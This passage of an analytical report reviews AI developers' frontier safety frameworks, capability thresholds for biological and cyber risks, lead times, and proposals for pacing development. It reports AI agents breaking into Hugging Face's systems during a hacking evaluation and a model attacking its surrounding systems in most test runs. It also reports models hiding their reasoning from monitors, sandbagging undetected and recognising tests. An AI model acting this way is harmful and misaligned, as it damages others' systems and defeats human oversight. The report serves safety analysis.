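Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on each criterion would score 54%.

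| Area | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks, including risk modelling | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

A forecast date is only useful if the threshold it refers to marks a real danger, so the low score for identifying risks matters. The researchers wanted each company to state how much risk it accepts, then pair every capability threshold with a measurable standard for its safeguards. A risk model should show why safeguards that meet the standard keep the risk within the limit. But every company scored below 25% on stating the risk it accepts, and most scored close to zero on looking for dangers nobody has listed yet. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance, which makes it hard to work back from a forecast date.

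It was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audits. These gaps are harder to excuse than the weak risk models, since other industries have filled such posts for decades.

The grades have limits. The researchers scored what companies had written, which may differ from what they do, and checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A well-prepared company that kept its plans private would score badly, and a company could raise its score by copying a competitor's sentences. Some of the researchers had also helped write the earlier proposal that the ideal came from, so a critic could reject the standard itself. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The combined score of 54% is more persuasive than any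 company's grade, because it counts only commitments that at least one company has already made.

### The cost of acting alone

A company that delays because of its own forecast pays for the delay and may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. The invented example below scores how well one company does under each combination of its own choice and its competitor's.

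| | Competitor waits | Competitor carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 3 | 0 |
| Company carries on | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the competitor does, the company gains a point by carrying on. The competitor reasons the same way, so both carry on and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by waiting. A promise to wait doesn't help much, because each would still gain by breaking it.

The example assumes that a company suffers little from its own haste. If carrying on while the competitor waits is instead worth only 2, because an accident could ruin the company, it will prefer to wait as long as it believes the competitor is waiting too. The companies then mainly need a way to check on each other. This second version fits OpenAI's written complaint in November that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

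Before the events of 2026, *Coordinated Pausing* proposed that when a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work and the other developers are told. They then pause related work until adequate precautions are in place. In the simplest version, the pause is voluntary and depends on public pressure, so the company with the most to gain from continuing could ignore it. The scheme also starts only after a test has found a dangerous capability, so developers would have to use early-warning tests as the trigger to gain any lead time.

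The two leading companies at first disagreed about who should decide how fast AI is developed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. A day before Anthropic's statement, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should ultimately determine the rules, not companies acting alone. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Sam Altman said that companies might have to slow down to give society time to prepare for new levels of capability.

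AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified capability level. The group suggests that starting with regulation in one country may be best. This would remove the dilemma between American companies, but not the one between the United States and China.

### Safety cases for training

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed ways to slow down without a general pause. OpenAI's first proposal was to make a safety case before training as well as before release. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, according to *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases in those industries as showing that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Showing this only before deployment may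 come too late for a frontier model, which can be stolen or escape its test environment before anyone deploys it.

A developer can argue that its model is safe because it lacks the dangerous ability, because safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or because it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The first argument fails once the model crosses the capability threshold. A developer can use a forecast of that crossing to estimate when it will have to rely on the other two arguments and how long it has to collect evidence for them.

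*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, describes the reinforcement learning guidelines that OpenAI published on 29 September. Under these guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating and should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested. If this happens more often than a limit set beforehand, the work should stop. Developers should also isolate training from the outside world, keep records that the agents can't alter, and use live monitoring that can pause a run automatically.

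Developers test the isolation by letting intermediate versions of the model try to break out. These tests are good evidence about the versions tested, but the finished model may be more capable. The developer therefore also needs to forecast the finished model's capabilities, and needs a safety margin between the strongest attacker it has tested and the strongest it expects to train.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of ability brings new complications. The September guidelines also don't cover internal use or release, although OpenAI has since described safety reviews for those stages. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi is unsure whether the guidelines would be enough, but thinks fully implementing them would be a vast improvement on current practice.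 A safety case would do most to solve the competition problem if outsiders could check it, because otherwise competitors have only the company's word that it is being careful.

### Shared thresholds and waiting periods

On 30 November OpenAI called for common standards based on two principles. First, there should be limits on how far AI surpasses people, which can rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Second, a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it crosses each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI would measure progress mainly by perplexity, and it wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the model reliably.

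If every developer had to meet the same conditions, the careful ones would no longer fall behind. But Jakub Pachocki's essay only proposed this. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) stresses that the essay announced no agreement between companies and no rule in force. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. It could define the thresholds and compare the companies' measurements, but three companies can't bind the rest of the industry.

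Anthropic has focused on the pace of development. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to require risk assessments, independent testing, and evaluators who work inside the companies. The legislation would also regulate the overall pace of development and limit how fast AI can improve itself. He still rejects a full pause, because he thinks that companies can build powerful AI safely and that a pause might let authoritarian states build it first.

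His company, Anthropic, also moved the start of its next training run from November to January and shifted technical staff to safety and security, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. Amodei called this a precaution, not a response to any incident. Anthropic announced the delay soon after raising $81 billion in its stock-market debut, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, so new shareholders bear some of the cost.

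Anthropic will also try out a waiting period. When it trains a model that advances its capabilities, it will wait 14 days before using that model to help develop more powerful successors. Amodei proposes an initial period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

A waiting period is useful because it doesn't depend on a correct forecast. If a model is far more capable than anyone expected, researchers are still guaranteed time to examine it before it speeds up the work on its successor. Anthropic's 2024 target for a full round of tests was about a month, so 14 days may be enough only for quicker, mostly automated checks. Sixty days would leave time for the full process, but neither period would be long enough for a laboratory trial. A waiting period also doesn't protect the model's weights from theft, which is possible from the first day.

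thezvi supports mandatory risk reports and testing but worries that both would lack teeth. He doesn't see how a law could specify a risk report that an unwilling company would find hard to game. Amodei also wants regulators to be able to block training or deployment when the risk is unacceptable. That power would give the reports more force, as long as the regulator had enough expertise to disagree with a company.

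### Do the thresholds move when they bind?

Critics suspect that companies keep their promises only until those promises become burdensome. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article by Obsolete, makes this case about the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define its fourth safety level, including tests for warning signs, by the time a model reached the third. It released Opus 4 with third-level protections but had not published those tests.

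Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that it had changed how its safety levels work in October 2024, and that its current policy does contain capability thresholds for the fourth level. This answers part of the criticism, since the revision was seven months old when Opus 4 came out and the company had published the wording of its changes. But Obsolete found that the removal of the promise was missing from the main list of revisions. The missing tests also matter more than a missing definition would have, because a company without warning-sign tests for the next level is unlikely to notice that its models are approaching it.

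OpenAI has a clause that critics could use in the same way. If another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains, but only if this doesn't increase the overall level of risk. That condition is reasonable for one company on one occasion. But SaferAI's researchers found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and they warn that standards could fall across the industry as a result.

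Revisions can tighten the rules as well as loosen them. OpenAI describes its August rewrite as part of a wider tightening as its models become more capable, and the measures it announced with it were stricter. Anthropic clearly loosened its rules when it removed its pledge to pause. The researchers who graded the frameworks found other commitments that had weakened without a clear justification. They argue that outsiders can't tell a sensible correction from an unjustified weakening unless companies publish each change and the reason for it.

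When a developer changes a threshold, it could assess its next model under both the old and new versions and publish both results, which would be stronger evidence than an explanation. This would take little extra effort while the old tests still work, and outsiders could see whether the old threshold would have required safeguards that the new one does not.

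## What happened when developers approached or crossed thresholds?

Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced several times that a model had reached one of their thresholds, or that they couldn't rule out that it had. These announcements and the system cards (safety reports) published with new models show how much warning the companies had and which safeguards were ready. Outsiders know only when a company announced a crossing, and the model may have had the ability for weeks by then.

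### Anthropic prepares for Claude Opus 4

In early 2025 Anthropic's weapons threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, was far enough below the threshold not to need stronger safeguards. But the model had improved on tasks that stand in for parts of biological weapons work, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold soon. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic decided after that launch to give its next frontier model stronger safeguards, even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted to be ready early and expected the first version of the safeguards to need several rounds of improvement.

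That next model was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. It did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the stand-in tasks, including some about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers reported that its performance differed in kind from that of any model they had tested before. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4 improved only modestly and stayed well short of the threshold. Anthropic couldn't determine whether Opus 4 had crossed it, and noted that this takes longer to determine as models get closer. The company therefore released Opus 4 with its third level of safeguards as a precaution.

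The decision came about three months before the release, and the safeguards were ready in time because Anthropic had started work on them much earlier. It had published its plans for them in October 2024, so the work took at least seven months. A company that started only after seeing the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would probably have been late.

Starting early also let Anthropic test its filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that didn't require them. Anthropic paid outside researchers to get past the filters. This and other testing revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic found ways to block. Any developer can test filters this way, although a filter that works on a weaker model may still fail on a stronger one.

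The safeguards covered less than the threshold did. The filters at first covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic exempted some users from them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* lists more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights, but the company designed them mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. One of the most promising controls, which was still preliminary, limits how fast data can leave the servers, so that a thief would need a long time to copy files as large as a model's weights.

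Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. In 2026 it instead found that its models had reached CB-1, the lower of its revised thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. By then the safeguards had been running for at least seven months. The 2025 precaution therefore looks early rather than mistaken, although the 2026 finding doesn't prove that Opus 4 itself had the ability, because it concerns later models and a revised threshold.

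### OpenAI's month of notice in biology

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach its High threshold for biology, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help. OpenAI gave no date. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said only that the company expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

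On 17 July, 29 days later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* confirms that it was the first model the company treated as High in biology.

Twenty-nine days was too short to build a full set of safeguards, but by June OpenAI had already put early versions on several models below the threshold, including o3. These safeguards combined refusals, automatic monitoring and human review, and OpenAI had used the experience to fix problems in the review process. The public warning therefore came after much of OpenAI's preparation. It was more useful to governments and biosecurity groups than to OpenAI, which invited them to a meeting on biological defence that July.

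The June warning may not have been a real forecast either. OpenAI runs dangerous-capability tests while its models are training, so it may already have had results from an early version of the model it released in July. Outsiders can't tell whether the company predicted the crossing or gave early notice of something it had measured.

More than a year later, OpenAI still couldn't say whether its models had crossed the capability threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, and Astra passed the alert threshold on three. On a set of multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory work, Astra scored 63%, below the alert threshold of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, above the threshold. This is a sensible upper limit because someone who stole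 the model could remove its refusals.

OpenAI thinks two of the tests Astra passed may be saturated. As a precaution, it still treats its models as High, but says laboratory studies could change that conclusion. The 29 days therefore measure the time from a warning to a decision, and nobody knows when, or whether, the models began to give novices meaningful help.

### No alert yet for Critical biology

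OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology covers models that help experts create highly dangerous new threats, or that complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. The company tests for it with biological design problems that use laboratory data unavailable to the model. The table shows three of the four tests. Higher scores mean better performance, and where OpenAI tested two versions of Astra, the table gives the higher score.

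| Test | Alert threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a modified virus shell will assemble | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Predicting how mutations change a human protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Predicting which animals' cells bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

Astra also did not reach the alert threshold on the fourth test, on the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria. Between Sol and Astra, OpenAI's rating for hacking rose from High to Critical, while two of these three scores barely changed. A developer that forecast a single date for "dangerous AI" would have been badly wrong about either hacking or the capabilities these tests measure.

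The distance to the alert thresholds is hard to turn into an estimate of when models will reach them. OpenAI set the thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and describes them as preliminary. No test has set off an alert yet, but OpenAI has started to prepare, as a frontier safety framework is supposed to ensure. It is writing four detailed scenarios of how a Critical model could cause harm, and it brought 25 specialists together for two days to discuss where attackers would get stuck and which safeguards would help.

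### Eight weeks' notice of High in cybersecurity

OpenAI's warning about hacking had a clearer basis. GPT-5 scored 27% on one set of hacking puzzles in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. OpenAI said in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025) that it expected the trend to continue and was planning as though each new model could reach High. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) adds that models could now work alone for longer, which makes attacks by persistent trial and error more practical.

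On 5 February 2026, 57 days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's rule of treating every new model as possibly High has an advantage over a forecast date because it still works if progress speeds up. When OpenAI adopted the rule, it was already training its models to refuse clearly harmful requests and monitoring their use for attacks. It planned to launch a programme soon to give vetted defenders more access, but was still deciding which abilities to restrict.

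The test behind the warning was nearly too easy to be useful. The score had risen from 27% to 76%, or from −1.0 to 1.2 in log-odds, and another three months at the same log-odds rate would have brought it to about 96%. Two results are too few for a serious forecast, but they were enough to show that OpenAI would soon need harder tests to see how close its models were to Critical. By September 2026, it had retired these puzzles and another of its High-level hacking tests because models had saturated them.

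### The case for calling Astra Critical

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company had come to this conclusion only the night before. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases it on internal tests from "the past few days" and on expert assessments. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model on 3 September.

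A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench is OpenAI's best-known result but the weakest part of the evidence. The benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The model receives a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, and has to develop an exploit. The Critical conditions are much harder because they concern unknown flaws and new strategies. OpenAI also suspects that Astra remembered some of the answers from its training data. On one task, the model failed to exploit the given flaw,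 then recalled a different one and used that.

OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the program far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, using far fewer tokens. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which can't have been in its training data.

The strongest evidence comes from tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 assistant agents. The experts monitored the run for safety and checked the results, but weren't allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had escaped a browser's protections and could run commands on the computer. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the browser's usual defences, and Astra adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In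 a separate test, it took less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a hardened operating system.

These are rule-in tests, but the first condition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes only one browser and one operating system. Outside testers found clearer limits. On 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 and Sol 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that most of the medium and hard challenges and all of the hardest ones remained unsolved. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These results may be consistent with OpenAI's, since OpenAI may have given the model more time or help.

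On a strict reading, then, the published evidence doesn't quite show that Astra met the first condition. OpenAI was still right to apply the rating, because it would have needed the safeguards as long as it couldn't rule the ability out. Later results have also made the rating look less cautious. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used a specialised model to find 81 unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. These results show that such discoveries extend well beyond a few chosen targets, but not what Astra could do unaided, because people directed the work and used a different model.

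### Was the August statement a forecast?

The August statement was an uncertain detection, because it concerned what Astra, a model OpenAI had already tested, could do at the time. Help Net Security described the statement as a preliminary assessment and stressed that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. Eleven days later, however, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk. If journalists read "cannot rule out" as "has found", other readers probably will too, which is another reason to publish a probability.

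In its August post, OpenAI mentions no earlier forecast that Astra would come this close to Critical. Under the framework, a forecast before training would have required stronger security from the start. By 7 August the weights existed and staff were using the model for internal work. OpenAI made its statement 27 days before the release, but after the model already had the ability.

OpenAI did have a usable warning. Six months passed between the first High rating, on 5 February, and the August statement. If OpenAI had treated High as the alert threshold for Critical, it would have had just enough time to build safeguards that take six months. By May, AISI had also reported that two models were far above its trend for hacking. Nobody could have known in February that the next step would take six months rather than two years, but a developer with a low break-even probability would have started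 building safeguards then anyway.

### What the earlier warnings had made ready

Since 2025, OpenAI had prepared mostly for customers who might misuse its models. For Astra, it could strengthen refusals and filters it had already used on several earlier models. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreak attempts seeking harmful hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol.

Customer vetting, which was only a plan in December, had become one of the main safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write an exploit proving that a flaw is real under ordinary access, and 92% under the access given to approved defenders. Refusing such requests also blocks legitimate work, because security engineers write these exploits to decide what to repair first. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at first than it ultimately wanted.

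Safeguards for OpenAI's own work were much less ready. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows that on 18 August a significant number of Astra projects were still paused because they didn't meet the new security requirements. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI had told the government that it planned to delay Astra's release.

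OpenAI had separately stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune calls this the first time the company had paused any development because of safety concerns. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, four days before the Critical rating. The restart was consistent with the framework if the new security requirements were adequate, but outsiders cannot check whether they were.

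OpenAI now required Astra to pass tests of whether it follows instructions and respects limits before staff could use it widely as a coding assistant. It also encrypted the weights, restricted network access, and began to monitor every use of Astra that involved tools. If the monitoring detects a likely violation of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

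OpenAI extended a similar system to customers, and that version can stop an agent automatically. Because it runs alongside the agent, a harmful action can still happen before it intervenes.

These measures took at least three weeks from the August statement, even though OpenAI had begun to strengthen its research systems after the Hugging Face break-in in July. An accident had therefore prompted some of the work that a forecast should have prompted. Without the break-in, the safeguards for development would have been even further behind in August.

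Some of the new safeguards may also weaken as models improve. The monitors read a model's written reasoning, and Astra can control what it writes there much better than Sol can. When testers told the models to follow rules about their reasoning, such as alternating between upper- and lower-case letters, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases of similar length and Sol in 16.1%. Astra also escaped detection when testers told it to underperform. OpenAI found these abilities by instructing the model to use them, and Astra otherwise broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. But if future models can hide their abilities from monitors, a developer could fail to notice that a model has crossed the next threshold.

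### A break-in by models below Critical

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. The models involved did not include Astra but did include GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, not Critical.

The break-in doesn't show that OpenAI rated Sol too low, because one intrusion at one company doesn't establish that Sol met either condition for Critical. Nobody has reported damage close to what OpenAI counts as severe harm either. The Critical threshold may therefore be set at the right level for the disasters it was meant to cover.

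The incident is much stronger evidence about what the risk models left out. For example, SaferAI's nine scenarios all assume a human attacker, but there was none at Hugging Face. OpenAI's analysis of Astra includes harmful actions that the model starts by itself, both during internal development and in released products.

A threshold that mainly governs release wouldn't have prevented the break-in, because it happened during an evaluation. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The company believes, based on later tests, that those safeguards would have prevented the incident. But with them on, the evaluation would have revealed less about the models' abilities.

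A dangerous-capability test thus runs a model at its full ability with its weakest safeguards. The developer has to choose how strongly to isolate the test before it learns how capable the model is, so it needs at least a rough forecast. A cautious rule would be to test every new model under the security required for one level above its expected rating. If OpenAI had followed this rule, it would have tested Sol as though it might be Critical.

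The framework left a gap here. Its rules on misaligned behaviour for High models covered large-scale internal use but not tests, and its stricter rules for development applied only to Critical models. OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap, because it concentrated on staff use of the most advanced models and on their main training runs, and didn't cover every run in which a model used tools. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing The Verge, reports that OpenAI didn't notice the intrusion when it happened.

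OpenAI has since applied stricter development safeguards to less capable models. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if a model is at least as capable as Sol. In its account of how it manages risk from training to release, OpenAI explained that by November it had also concluded that it should train frontier models without any live internet connection. These changes address the gap more directly than a lower Critical threshold would have.

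The incident also shows why a capability rating can't measure the whole danger from a model that acts by itself, which depends on how often the model tries to do something harmful as well as on whether it would succeed. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the systems around it instead of solving the task. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs. Astra, which is much better at hacking, never did.

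Suppose that 10% of Sol's break-in attempts and 50% of Astra's would succeed (both figures are invented). Sol would then cause a break-in in 5.6% of runs, and Astra would have to make an attempt in 11% of runs to be equally dangerous. A capability threshold reflects only the success rates, so it would rank Astra as more dangerous.

However, Astra may make such attempts too rarely for a test to reveal them. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also pointed to signs that the model recognises when it is being tested. Developers therefore shouldn't relax a capable model's containment just because it has behaved well in tests.

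### Warnings, crossings and lead times

Lead time in the table runs from a company's warning, or its decision to prepare, to the day it announced that a model had crossed the threshold or began to treat one as having crossed. None of these warnings gave a probability or a date, so nobody can score them as forecasts. For CB-1, lead time starts with the precaution taken for Claude Opus 4.

| Threshold | Warning | Crossing | Lead time | Safeguards |
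|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons, third level of safeguards | After the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | May 2025, Claude Opus 4, not ruled out | About 3 months | Ready at release, with filters only for biology |
| OpenAI, biology, High | 18 June 2025 | 17 July 2025, ChatGPT agent, treated as High | 29 days | Early versions already in use on o3 |
| Anthropic, weapons, CB-1 | May 2025, precaution for Claude Opus 4 | 2026, found to be reached | At least 7 months | In place since May 2025 |
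| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | 10 December 2025 | 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, treated as High | 57 days | Refusals and monitoring in use, vetted access still in preparation |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | 7 August 2026, not ruled out | 1 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, confirmed | None before the ability appeared, 27 days before release | Misuse safeguards well advanced, some internal work paused until security was ready |
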